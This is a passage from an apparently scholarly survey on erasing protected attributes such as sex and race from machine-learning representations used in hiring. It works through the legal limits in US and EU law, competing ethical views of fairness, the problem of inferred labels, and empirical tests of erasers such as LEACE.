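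Burrows replies that the law forbids only *unjustified* disparities and protects every group equally. An employer whose criteria measure ability to do the job has a defence and doesn't need a quota. Other former EEOC leaders, whose statement Husch Blackwell summarises, object that the opinion gives no evidence that the law pushes employers to decide by race. They add that it relies on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci*, although the majority had already reconciled the two duties.

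*Ricci* shows that one employer reacted as the objection predicts, but the employer, a city, lost the case, so others now have a strong reason not to copy it. Neither side offers figures on how common such reactions are. The proposed presumption is also harder to defend for learned representations than for ordinary tests. A judge can see roughly why a typing test might be relevant to a typist's job, but cannot see why the 412th number in an embedding should be relevant to any job. If courts presumed that it was relevant, employers would lose their main legal reason to check.

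An eraser makes the same edit to everyone's file, but an employer may adopt it because it changes who gets hired, so neither side's account fully fits it. According to the opinion, even neutral measures are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. But also according to the opinion, refusing an equally good alternative with less disparity suggests a discriminatory motive. An employer who accepts the alternative because it reduces disparity therefore seems to do what the opinion condemns.

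A court could resolve this by asking whether the erased information helped predict performance. If it did not, removing it resembles dropping an irrelevant diploma requirement. If it did, the employer has given up some accuracy to change the result, and the comparison with New Haven becomes harder to avoid.

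## Ethical views on what should be removed

Whether an employer should give up some accuracy to change who gets hired is an ethical question as well as a legal one. Some people think the decision-maker should be blind to the protected trait, while others would block only the illegitimate ways it affects a decision. A third group judges the outcome and would openly use the trait to correct it. Constructivists doubt that anyone can separate a trait such as sex from the social facts that give it meaning.

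### A gap in experience

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and both groups finished their training 11 years ago on average. The men have since spent an average of one year caring for children or relatives and ten years in paid work. The women have spent an average of four years on such care and seven in paid work. The distribution of years in paid work has the same shape in both groups, with a standard deviation of two years.

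One of the women has worked for eight years and spent three years caring for relatives, while one of the men has worked for ten years and spent one year caring for relatives. Three simple rules rank them differently.

| Rule | Woman | Man | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare years of paid work, ignoring sex | 8 | 10 | Man |
| Compare years of paid work with the average for the applicant's own sex | +1 | 0 | Woman |
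| Count years of care as years of work | 11 | 11 | Neither |

An employer could defend each rule as a way of removing sex from the decision.

### Blindness to the trait

The first view is that people should be treated the same whatever their sex, even if sex helps to predict how well they will work. Sargeant and Magnusson call this formal equality of treatment, and find it in the ban on direct discrimination. Hellman's *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020) lists reasons philosophers give for restricting classification by race or sex: it is often demeaning, can limit people's freedom, and can fail to respect their autonomy.

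The simplest form of blindness leaves out the "sex" column. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (2020) observes that this avoids the appearance of disparate treatment but warns that it can have unexpected consequences. In the experience case, omitting the column gives the first rule in the table. The man ranks higher, and a woman with ten years of work would have ranked equally with him.

A stricter form of blindness would also remove sex from the rest of the file, as an overall eraser such as LEACE is designed to do. As in the earlier example of the qualification test, an eraser can do this by following the second rule and subtracting the average for each applicant's sex. A woman with eight years of work then looks the same as a man with 11, so the stricter form treats people with equal experience differently because of their sex, which the simpler form forbids.

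Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, object that ignoring group membership can cause mistakes. They imagine a minority culture that steers its most talented students towards engineering and the less talented towards finance, while the majority does the reverse. An employer who looks for talent among economics graduates will choose the wrong members of the minority. Career breaks could mislead employers in a similar way. If most women's breaks were for care and most men's followed a dismissal, a break would be weaker evidence of a woman's ability than of a man's, but an employer who didn't know applicants' sex would have to interpret both alike.

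A defender of blindness can reply that employers who are free to interpret the same career break differently for men and women will often rely on stereotypes. The employer could instead ask every applicant why they took the break. That would solve the problem in this example without using the applicant's sex, but it does not help when nobody has recorded the relevant fact.

### Cutting only illegitimate routes

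Others find it acceptable for sex to affect a decision in some ways but not in others. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) represents these ways as paths in a causal graph, where an arrow from one variable to another means the first affects the second.

Kilbertus and colleagues' main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants were admitted. The gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to departments that were harder to enter. Someone who thinks admissions may fairly depend on the choice of department would not regard the overall gap as discrimination. On that view, department choice is what Kilbertus and colleagues call a resolving variable, one that the protected attribute affects in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. They reserve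 "proxy" for a variable that the attribute affects and that people decide should not influence the outcome. This definition is narrower than the statistical one used so far.

A sceptic starts by objecting to every route from sex to the decision except those that pass through a resolving variable, while a more permissive person starts by objecting only to routes that pass through a proxy.

A sceptic who regards experience as resolving would leave the experience gap alone and remove other traces of sex, such as gendered wording in reference letters. Someone who regards years of care as a proxy would reach a different answer. It is not enough to leave those years out of the model, because they also reduce experience. If each year of care costs one year of paid work, the method of Kilbertus and colleagues cancels the effect by adding the year back:

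score = w × (years of paid work + years of care)

Here w is the weight the model gives to experience. This is the third rule in the table, and it gives the two applicants equal scores.

An engineer could try to get the same result by making years of care the attribute to erase. That works in this example, but Kilbertus and colleagues warn against treating features as fair just because someone has subtracted whatever a proxy predicts from them. Suppose employers also hire women later than men for reasons unrelated to care. Women would have more years of care and less experience, so a regression would count part of the hiring delay as an effect of care, and the correction would give too much credit for each year of care.

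Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, would remove only the predictive power that a feature gets from its correlation with the protected trait, as with the Huntington's support group mentioned earlier. Their test is whether the feature still predicts the outcome after controlling for the trait. Suppose that, in the employer's past records, each year of experience adds one point to a worker's performance rating, and men receive 2.5 points more than women with equal experience. A regression that omits sex gives each year 1.3 points, because experience is partly a proxy for being a man. Including sex reduces this to one point.

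Prince and Schwarcz describe a correction by the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor, which fits the model with sex included and then gives every applicant the population average for sex. This correction reduces the man's lead over the woman from 2.6 points to 2. The remaining lead is acceptable under this test because experience predicts ratings within each sex. The reason women have less experience is irrelevant to the test.

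Critics can object that the judgment of discrimination depends entirely on which features people label as resolving. An employer who labels experience as resolving makes the gap acceptable by definition, and data alone cannot prove the employer wrong. Kilbertus and colleagues prove a version of this point. They construct two populations with identical statistics in which the same feature is the best predictor. In one, the attribute affects the feature, which affects the outcome. In the other, the feature is another measurement with the attribute added to it. If people accept the feature as resolving, the predictor is free of unresolved discrimination in the first population but not in the second. A probe or eraser that uses only these statistics cannot distinguish the two populations.

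They reply that every fairness standard depends on such assumptions, and that a causal graph at least opens them to dispute. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), which includes the same work, makes "deliberate judgment calls" about causal influences central to the proposal. This reply is convincing if the people affected by the decision can see and dispute the graph, but less so if the employer draws it alone.

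### Judging the outcome

Anti-subordination theory, which the legal scholar Owen Fiss developed in the 1970s, objects to practices that worsen the position of already disadvantaged groups. On this view, an employer may need to know an applicant's sex to avoid such practices. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) cites a 2018 argument by Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova that openly treating groups differently reduces disparities more effectively than indirect methods and is easier to reason about.

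Hellman offers a moral reason to care about such disparities. She argues that people should avoid "compounding" an injustice, which means making its harm worse by basing a decision on the injustice or its direct effects. In one of her examples, the state unjustly underfunded Aliyah's school, so she lacks skills that employers want. An employer who rejects her for lacking those skills adds to the harm of the original injustice, even though the employer did not cause it.

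The women in the experience case resemble Aliyah if unjust expectations led them to take on more care. Hellman would then count their lost years as a reason against using experience to reject them. Other considerations, including the employer's need for skilled staff, can outweigh this reason. Hellman accepts that this reason may make a difference only for applicants slightly less qualified than their competitors. It might therefore help the woman with eight years of work against the man with ten, but probably not against one with 20.

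Removing experience from the file might not be enough. Hellman describes a lender that stops using salary because discrimination has lowered Black applicants' salaries. The lender uses credit history, health and marital status instead, but discrimination may have affected these too. Similarly, a learned representation could still encode the effects of caregiving through job titles, references and gaps between dates.

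One difficulty is that the employer does not know why a particular woman has less experience. She may have wanted to stay at home, or an illness in the family may have left her no choice. Hellman replies that people must act on the best evidence they have, and that the reason to avoid compounding injustice weakens as injustice becomes a less likely explanation. She leaves open whether people should also avoid compounding mere misfortune.

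Dwork and colleagues' method corrects outcomes while limiting arbitrary choices. It starts from a measure of how similar any two people are for the task, and requires similar people to have similar chances. For example, if the measure puts two applicants 0.1 apart, their chances of being hired may differ by at most ten percentage points.

When this rule would leave a group behind, their "fair affirmative action" matches members of that group to members of the other. The matching keeps the total distance small and keeps similar women together, and each woman then receives the same chances as the men she is matched to. In the experience case, matching by rank pairs a woman who has worked for 8 years with a man who has worked for 11. The stricter form of blindness gave the same result, although its supporters want to hide sex, while affirmative action uses it openly.

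Equal hiring rates alone would not protect people who have less work experience because they spent time caring for someone. An employer could hire as many women as men by choosing only women who had never cared for anyone. Dwork and colleagues give similar examples, which is why they require treating similar people within each group similarly, as well as equal rates between groups.

That requirement does not help men who have spent years as carers. A man with seven years of work and four of care has worked three years less than the average for men, while a woman with the same record is average for women. Correcting for sex therefore ranks him below her, whereas counting years of care would treat them alike. Someone who wants to improve women's position as a group might accept this result, but an employer who wants to stop penalising carers should not.

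### The trait and its social meaning

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, reject the assumption that sex is separate from its social effects. Causal graphs require modularity, meaning that someone can change one causal link while everything else stays the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that modularity makes no sense for a social category, because many of its supposed effects are constitutive, which means they are part of what the category is.

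Catholicism is their first example. Sunday Mass and belief in the resurrection are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. A researcher who tries to measure the effect of being Catholic apart from all such beliefs and practices has nothing clear left to measure. An individual Catholic may skip Mass, but if the whole religion abandoned it, "Catholic" would mean something different.

They make the same argument about sex and university subjects. "Math is a male-y thing" means, among other things, that more men apply to study it and that people associate it with men. These patterns are part of what sex means in society. The expectation that women will care for relatives is arguably part of it too, so an employer who penalizes a woman for the resulting gap in work experience is penalizing her partly for being a woman. On this view, experience is not a neutral qualification that an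 engineer can keep while removing sex.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann recommend diagramming the social facts that make up a category, then arguing on moral grounds about which ways of acting on those facts are wrong. They do not propose a method for erasing protected attributes from representations. For the two applicants, the question would be whether rewarding uninterrupted careers is a wrongful way of acting on women's social position.

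In defense of causal models, Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory behind causal graphs, argues that an intervention can be meaningful even if nobody could carry it out. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that the difficulty is conceptual rather than practical. They compare it to removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, which leaves something that is no longer water. Kilbertus and colleagues partly avoid the dispute by intervening on proxies, such as a name, instead of on sex itself. It is easy to imagine one woman having spent fewer years caregiving, but harder to say what sex would mean in a society where women had never done more caregiving than men.

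A more practical worry is that almost any job requirement could turn out to be part of sex or race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that acting on sex is not always wrongful, but they acknowledge that deciding when it is wrongful requires a moral theory, which they do not supply. Their argument is therefore a reason to doubt that an eraser has isolated sex, but it does not settle which applicant the employer should hire.

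### Where the views part

Researchers disagree about who should decide whether a feature is legitimate. Kilbertus and colleagues leave the decision to modellers and stakeholders. Dwork and colleagues trust the firm less, and expect a regulator to impose the measure of similarity between people or a civil rights organisation to propose one, with the public free to criticise it. Prince and Schwarcz suggest that legislators or regulators could approve permitted features in advance, or require a plausible causal explanation for each. For example, a life insurer might explain that stained teeth predict early death because they suggest smoking, but would struggle to give such an explanation for a hairstyle.

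Hellman asks each decision-maker to weigh the injustice, but recognises that doing so can put them at a competitive disadvantage. An insurer that doesn't charge victims of domestic abuse higher premiums may lose customers to rivals with lower prices, so a law binding all insurers may be necessary.

The views also differ on whether the task label carries past injustice. Hellman distinguishes data that injustice has made inaccurate from accurate data about differences that injustice caused. The employer's ratings may contain both. Men's ratings average 5.5 points higher than women's, and 3 of those points come from experience. If managers underrated women, the other 2.5 points are an error that better assessment would remove. The 3 points from experience may measure real skill, so more accurate data would preserve them even if an unfair division of care produced the difference.

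Finally, ethical views differ on whether the goal is equal treatment or equal standing in society. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. Rejecting them is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it lacks the particular wrong of sex discrimination because earlobes do not affect people's position in society. Someone who cares only about equal treatment has less reason to distinguish it from sex discrimination.

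### What the choice of eraser assumes

An engineer who chooses between overall and task-conditional erasure takes a side on the first two disagreements. Kilbertus and colleagues show how this choice corresponds to which variables are labelled resolving. If no variable is resolving, their standard becomes a causal counterpart of independence, the aim of overall erasure. If only the task label Y is resolving, it becomes a causal counterpart of separation, the aim of task-conditional erasure. The match is imperfect because erasers remove statistical associations whatever their cause, while the causal standards forbid only certain routes of influence.

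Task-conditional erasure lets whoever chose the task label decide which group differences count as legitimate, even though that label may record prejudice. Overall erasure does not let the label justify any group difference, even one that reflects skill.

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) describes two worldviews that fit the choice between task-conditional and overall erasure. "What you see is what you get" assumes that measurements reliably describe the people measured, and "we're all equal" assumes that groups do not really differ in the relevant respect. An engineer who conditions erasure on the recorded label acts as if the first were true. Overall erasure fits the second, although someone could also choose it because they think real differences between groups are unjust.

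Neither eraser will keep the 3 points due to experience and remove the other 2.5 if it uses the original ratings. The employer would first have to correct the ratings, and could then use task-conditional erasure to preserve the difference due to experience. If the employer also counted years of care as experience, and the combined totals had the same distribution for men and women, both sexes would qualify at the same rate, β would be zero, and the two erasers' aims would no longer conflict.

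## Whether protected labels may be used to build an eraser

Fitting any eraser requires labels for the protected attribute, as He and colleagues note, so an employer that wants its hiring model to ignore race must first find out many people's race. In the United States, the main question is whether using these labels is itself disparate treatment. In Europe, the employer must also show that data protection law lets it hold them.

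### Three uses of a label

LEACE and the conditional autoencoder's encoder need labels only during fitting, but other methods also need them afterwards. Post-hoc orthogonalization, which made chest tubes easier to detect in the X-ray experiment, subtracts the average difference between the groups, so the engineer must know the attribute of everyone whose representation is released. Group-specific thresholds don't change the representation but apply a different cut-off to each group, so the employer needs each person's label when making a decision.

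| Use of the label | Example | Whose labels | Can identical files get different results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting only | LEACE, the autoencoder's encoder | People in the fitting sample | No |
| Every record at release | Post-hoc orthogonalization, Oracle LEACE | Everyone whose file is edited | Yes |
| Decision time | Separate cut-offs for men and women | Everyone the employer judges | Yes |

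If a man and a woman submit files with the same numbers, LEACE gives them the same edited numbers, while orthogonalization gives them different ones because it subtracts a different amount for each sex.

### The dispute in the United States

The second and third uses are hard to defend in US employment law. In 1991 Congress banned employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban was a response to "race norming", in which public employment agencies ranked job-seekers' aptitude scores within their own racial group. Separate cut-offs for a hiring model's scores would probably break this rule, and orthogonalization looks much like race norming applied to every number in an applicant's file.

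Scholars disagree about whether protected labels may be used only for fitting. Fagan cites Pauline Kim, who argues that some methods of removing bias are not discrimination and need no special scrutiny. Jason Bent thinks race-aware methods need the same justification as affirmative action. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang observe that such methods necessarily consider race, which may conflict with affirmative action law. Sandra Mayson warns that using race in a model may be intentional discrimination.

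Defenders can point out that a fitted eraser doesn't take an applicant's race as an input and edits everyone's file by the same formula. They can also cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the firefighters' case described earlier. The Supreme Court objected that New Haven had discarded the exam results because of the successful candidates' race, after those candidates had prepared for and taken the exams. But it added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

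When an employer adopts an eraser therefore matters. An employer that fits one on last year's applicants and adopts it before seeing this year's can argue that it was designing a test. But if it ranks this year's applicants first, then reruns the ranking with an eraser because it dislikes the racial breakdown, it is in much the same position as New Haven.

Opponents can reply that the formula may work out each applicant's race for itself. For a binary attribute, the two edits are

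LEACE: X′ = X − Δ × (L − p) / R²

Orthogonalization: X′ = X − Δ × (A − p)

Here Δ is the difference between the two groups' average rows, p is the share of people with A = 1, L is the best linear prediction of A from X, and R² is the share of A's variance that L explains. If L equals A, R² is 1 and the two edits are identical. Gender could be predicted almost perfectly from the admissions embeddings, so an eraser fitted on them would come fairly close to adjusting each applicant's numbers by gender. A court that looks at substance might treat the two methods alike.

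Opponents can also cite *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the 2023 case on university admissions. Harvard argued that race only ever counted in an applicant's favor. The Supreme Court answered that places are limited, so favoring one applicant disadvantages another. An eraser that changes who gets in also leaves some applicants worse off. Defenders can reply persuasively that Harvard's staff considered each applicant's own race, and that every change to a selection rule leaves some applicants worse off, even one that makes the rule more accurate.

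The ruling lets universities give credit for a quality such as courage that an applicant showed in overcoming discrimination. An essay about that experience usually reveals the writer's race, so a university that erases race from its representation of the essay may also weaken the evidence of courage.

None of these cases involved an algorithm, and recent federal positions focus on a measure's purpose. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups need no extra evidence to bring a Title VII claim, so a white or male applicant could challenge an eraser on the same terms as anyone else. The Office of Legal Counsel, as described earlier, objects to neutral measures that aim to change the racial balance, and that objection would apply even if an employer used labels only to fit the eraser. The courts have not gone that far. In *Coalition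 for TJ* (2023), a federal appeals court upheld a selective high school's new race-neutral admissions criteria despite the challengers' claim that the school board wanted to change the racial mix, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case.

The defenders have the better argument when an employer can show that its training scores underrated one group and that the eraser stops the model from copying the error. The employer is then removing an influence of race from its decisions, which is hard to describe as a racial preference. Its case is much weaker if its records contain only a target for the proportion of each group to hire.

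### Fagan's test of proxy power

Fagan proposes a test that compares models instead of examining motives. A decision tool would be acceptable if it has the weakest "total proxy power" among the tools that achieve the same lawful goal. If two models predict loan repayment equally well and only one uses zip codes, the lender should use the other. When removing proxies reduces accuracy, Fagan suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop caps on permissible proxy power. A feature that substitutes almost perfectly for race would create liability regardless of intent.

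The analogy is with two bombers, one who attacks a munitions factory knowing that 100 civilians will die and one who kills 100 civilians deliberately. Moral philosophers distinguish between them, but a lawmaker who wants to reduce harm asks whether precision weapons could destroy the factory while killing only 50.

This test would favour an eraser that reduces proxy power without reducing accuracy. It would also require protected labels, since nobody can measure how well zip codes stand in for race without data on people's race. Fagan would leave it to claimants to find the better model, provided they can get data for testing. But the test is only a proposal, and it does not settle whether a court would let an employer use race labels to build the less discriminatory model.

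### Sensitive data in Europe

UK discrimination law is more permissive about using the label itself. Sargeant and Magnusson argue that using a protected attribute to improve a model's accuracy may be lawful if nobody is treated less favourably as a result, though they found no official UK guidance on using such attributes in automated decisions. Separate cut-offs for each sex would fail that condition, because someone rejected under the higher cut-off could say that their sex was the reason.

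Data protection law also restricts the use of protected labels. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, such as racial or ethnic origin, religious belief, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so an employer can fit an eraser for sex on an ordinary legal basis, such as a legitimate interest. The employer needs an exception to fit one for ethnicity or for pregnancy, which is health data, even though erasing pregnancy may do more than erasing sex to prevent a direct discrimination claim.

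Inferring a trait instead of collecting it does not avoid the rule. In 2022 the CJEU held that publishing the name of an official's partner can amount to processing data about sexual orientation, because readers can infer it. In 2024 it held that a customer's online order for pharmacy-only medicines is health data, even if the medicines are only probably for the customer. A label for religion inferred from a surname is therefore likely to count as special-category data. The same reasoning might cover an embedding that reveals ethnicity, though neither case concerned embeddings. If it does, an employer would need an exception before fitting any eraser.

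Explicit consent is one exception, but it is a doubtful basis in hiring because applicants may fear that refusing will count against them. UK law has a separate condition for monitoring equality of opportunity between groups. This condition excludes processing for decisions about a particular person, so it suits audits well and fitting an eraser fairly well, but does not suit group-specific thresholds.

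The main argument for more permissive rules is that bias is hard to find without labels. *Analysing the EU AI Act's Treatment of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Kgomosotho, 2025) describes a complaint about Facebook's job advertisements. Women made up 85–97% of the users who saw advertisements for secretaries, and men 96% of those who saw advertisements for mechanics. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found unlawful discrimination. The algorithm appeared to rely on neutral data, and calculating these percentages required knowing users' sex.

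### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 contained an exception that let providers, the companies that develop AI systems, process special-category data to detect and correct bias in "high-risk" systems. These include many systems used in hiring, education and lending. The exception did not cover deployers, the organisations that use the systems, or developers of other AI systems.

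The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a, which also covers deployers and the providers of other AI systems and models. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). In January, the EU's data protection bodies had urged legislators to keep such processing strictly necessary and clearly limited, as the National Law Review reports, and the final deal reinstated the "strict necessity" standard (Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*).

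Anyone who relies on Article 4a must meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and a duty of confidentiality.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
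- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not have worked.

LEACE fits these conditions well. It uses the labels only to calculate the covariance between the attribute and each number in the representation (768 numbers for a BERT embedding). The engineer can then delete everyone's label and keep the eraser. Orthogonalization needs the label of every new applicant, and an employer would struggle to show that collecting those labels is strictly necessary when LEACE can equalise the group averages without them.

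The ban on sharing prevents an employer from sending its applicants' ethnicity to the company that supplies its embeddings, but Article 4a lets the employer fit the eraser itself. Alternatively, the supplier could fit an eraser on its own data and send the employer only the matrix. This would avoid sharing labels, but the guarantee might not hold for the employer's applicants.

Xenidis (2025), in *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe*, calls for testing before, during and after deployment. However, an employer that has deleted its protected labels cannot use the same people to test the eraser again or refit it after the supplier updates the model. It would have to collect new labels and justify them again.

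In December 2026, EU employers have permission to process this data but no duty under the AI Act to look for bias. The high-risk rules on hiring, which include a duty to examine training data for bias, apply from 2 December 2027 and cover systems already on the market by then only if someone substantially modifies them (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)). According to the omnibus, providers may use the exception earlier to prepare. Article 4a extends the exception to deployers and other developers but expressly creates no duty for them to detect bias.

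A separate proposal would amend the GDPR, but it is not yet law. The EU's member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, and the Parliament is expected to agree its own in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The member states would tolerate special-category data in AI training only if it is incidental and left over. A company that finds such data would have to delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. This allowance would not cover an employer that deliberately collects ethnicity labels to fit an eraser, so Article 4a would remain the relevant exception.

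### When nobody has recorded the attribute

An employer with permission to use labels may still not have them. The most direct source is self-report, which Isley and colleagues used for gender. Some people decline to answer, and they may differ from those who answer. An eraser fitted on the people who answered equalises the averages only among them.

Others infer the attribute. Federal rules have long stopped US lenders from asking most borrowers about their race, except for home loans and a few other purposes, so analysts often estimate it from surnames and addresses. The usual method combines the two with Bayes' rule:

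P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group 1 and 40% to group 2, and a neighbourhood is home to 0.1% of group 1 and 0.3% of group 2. Multiplying the two percentages for each group gives 0.06% for group 1 and 0.12% for group 2, so a person with that surname in that neighbourhood has a one-third chance of belonging to group 1. An analyst who assigns everyone to their likelier group will misclassify about a third of these people. The method also assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group.

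Whether such errors spoil an eraser depends on the kind of error more than on how many there are. Let Â be the inferred label, e₁ the share of people with A = 1 who get the wrong label, and e₀ the same share for A = 0. If the errors are random within each group, then

Cov(X, Â) = (1 − e₀ − e₁) × Cov(X, A)

The label errors shrink the covariance but do not change its direction. LEACE uses only the direction, so with enough data it produces the same eraser as it would from perfect labels. If e₁ is 40% and e₀ is 20%, the covariance shrinks to 0.4 of its true size, and the engineer needs data from about six times as many people to estimate the direction equally well.

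Errors in labels inferred from addresses are not random. Suppose half of 1,000 applicants belong to an ethnic minority, and an employer labels everyone in one district as a member. The district is home to 300 of the 500 minority applicants and 100 of the other 500, so the labels are again wrong for 40% of minority applicants and 20% of the others. Two numbers represent each applicant. The first is 1 for minority applicants and 0 for everyone else, perhaps because it reflects a language on their résumés. The second is 1 for applicants who live in the district and 0 for the rest.

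LEACE, fitted on the inferred labels, makes the second number constant and changes the first as follows.

| First number after erasure | Lives in the district | Lives elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Minority applicants | 0.75 (300 people) | 1.17 (200 people) |
| Other applicants | −0.25 (100 people) | 0.17 (400 people) |

A cut-off at 0.5 still identifies every applicant's ethnicity, because everyone above it belongs to the minority and everyone below it does not. The average is 0.5 in both columns, so a linear probe trained on the inferred labels does not detect this and the eraser appears to work. If the label errors had been random at the same rates, LEACE would have made the first number constant, given enough data.

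Replacing the yes-or-no labels with probabilities does not help. The probability of belonging to the minority is 75% in the district and 33% elsewhere, and these values produce the same eraser. Probabilities would be good enough only if the representation revealed nothing more about ethnicity, on average, than the address does, but a résumé usually reveals more.

An employer that fits an eraser on inferred labels should therefore test it on people who have reported their own ethnicity. The test group can be much smaller than the fitting sample. In this example, 20 volunteers, ten from each group, would be enough to expose the failure.

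## Whether erasing a representation makes decisions fairer

Erasing a protected attribute makes some decisions much fairer and barely changes others. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, edited the race and gender directions inside language models that screen job applicants. Before the edit, interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by up to 11 percentage points. The edit brought every gap below 2.5 points. But when Holstege and colleagues erased gender from biographies, the gap in how often a classifier recognised men's and women's professions fell only from 14.2 points to between 12.1 and 13.3.

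This is partly because the two studies compare different things. Karvonen and Marks gave the model the same résumé under different names, so the whole gap came from the name. Biographies of real men and women also differ in what they describe.

### Early tests on word embeddings

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether less biased embeddings lead to less biased applications, as many early researchers had assumed. They measured bias in word embeddings with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which checks, for example, whether male words are closer to career words and female words closer to family words. They then raised or lowered the bias, trained an application on each altered set of embeddings, and measured how much worse it performed for one group than for another.

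One application was coreference resolution, which identifies whom a pronoun refers to. A biased system often fails at this when "she" refers to a farmer. The others detected hate speech in English and Spanish. Across hundreds of models, no correlation held for every task and language. The clearest correlation was a moderate one in coreference resolution, and it appeared with one type of embedding but not with another.

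Later studies traced part of this result to mismatched measurements. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that a strong correlation between one measure of bias in representations and bias in decisions disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the two were measured on different datasets. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the 2020 analysis using words taken from the tasks. It found moderate to high correlations for pronouns, but still little or none for hate speech. Even embeddings with a WEAT score of zero produced a gap of about 0.1 in the pronoun system's F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1.

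These studies are weak evidence about modern erasers. WEAT summarises similarities between short lists of words. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues avoided methods that delete a gender direction because they expected these to improve WEAT scores without changing the application's behaviour. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test erasers directly.

### Predicting professions after linear erasure

Holstege and colleagues applied three linear erasers to BERT embeddings of the Bias in Bios biographies and predicted each person's profession from a list of 28. The gap in the table is the difference between men's and women's true-positive rates, which are the shares of men and women in a given profession whom the classifier correctly assigns to it.

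| | Accuracy, old classifier | Gap, old classifier | Accuracy, refitted | Gap, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 81.3% | 14.2 points | 81.6% | 14.2 points |
| SAL | 78.4% | 13.3 points | 81.5% | 12.9 points |
| LEACE | 81.1% | 12.1 points | 81.6% | 13.1 points |
| SPLINCE | 81.1% | 12.4 points | 81.6% | 13.3 points |

Linear guardedness does not rule out gaps within a profession, and every eraser left at least 85% of the gap. Refitting the classifier also undid about half of the improvement from LEACE and SPLINCE, much as it had in Belrose and colleagues' test.

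Holstege and colleagues also tested what happens when profession is closely linked to gender in the training data. They reduced the task to recognising professors and chose 75,000 biographies, half of them professors'. In the most skewed version, 90% of the men and 10% of the women were professors, which gives a β of 0.8. Gender and profession were unrelated in the 25,000 test biographies, so a classifier that had learned to treat men as professors would do badly on female professors and on men with other jobs. To detect this, the researchers reported worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of gender and profession.

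As the skew increased, SPLINCE outperformed LEACE and SAL on both overall and worst-group accuracy. At the greatest skew, LEACE kept only 7% of the squared length of the covariance with profession and SAL kept 0.1%, while SPLINCE kept all of it by design. The classifier in this test was trained with a penalty on large weights. When the researchers reduced that penalty almost to zero, the three methods performed alike, as the theorem about refitting predicts. The choice of eraser can therefore affect fairness, but mainly when the training data are heavily skewed and the later model is regularised or frozen.

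### Fairness measures for nonlinear erasers

Full independence would guarantee equal selection rates. The 2026 papers test how close trained nonlinear erasers come to equal rates by erasing race, inferred from dialect, from representations of DIAL tweets and then predicting the tweets' sentiment. Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator reduced both the gap in predictions between the two dialect groups (the parity gap) and the gap in true-positive rates. At any given gap, sentiment accuracy was higher with DeepSeek embeddings than with BERT's.

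*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* compares Obliviator with the conditional autoencoder on BERT embeddings. At a parity gap of about 3 points, sentiment accuracy was roughly 69% with the autoencoder, 67% with Obliviator trained on sentiment labels, and 60% with Obliviator trained without them (guessing gives 55%). At a true-positive gap of about 4 points, accuracy was 70% with the autoencoder and barely 60% with Obliviator trained without sentiment labels.

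Both gaps can be small at once, but independence and separation conflict when β is not zero, so reducing one gap to zero usually leaves the other nonzero.

Another experiment by Simai and colleagues shows that making an attribute harder to predict from a representation does not always narrow the gap between groups. They took the internal features of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, for prompts labelled toxic or non-toxic, and applied several edits meant to make the features of toxic prompts resemble those of non-toxic ones. They then trained new probes to predict toxicity from the edited features. They also used a fixed classifier to sort the prompts into 20 topics, and measured how its true-positive rates differed between toxic and non-toxic prompts.

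| Edit | Toxicity accuracy, new probe | Gap in topic recognition | Topic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 0.195 | 52.0% |
| Adding a fixed direction | 100.0% | 0.194 | 40.1% |
| Matching averages | 99.2% | 0.121 | 47.9% |
| Matching averages and covariances | 71.3% | 0.160 | 41.7% |
| Autoencoder | 77.1% | 0.080 | 44.8% |

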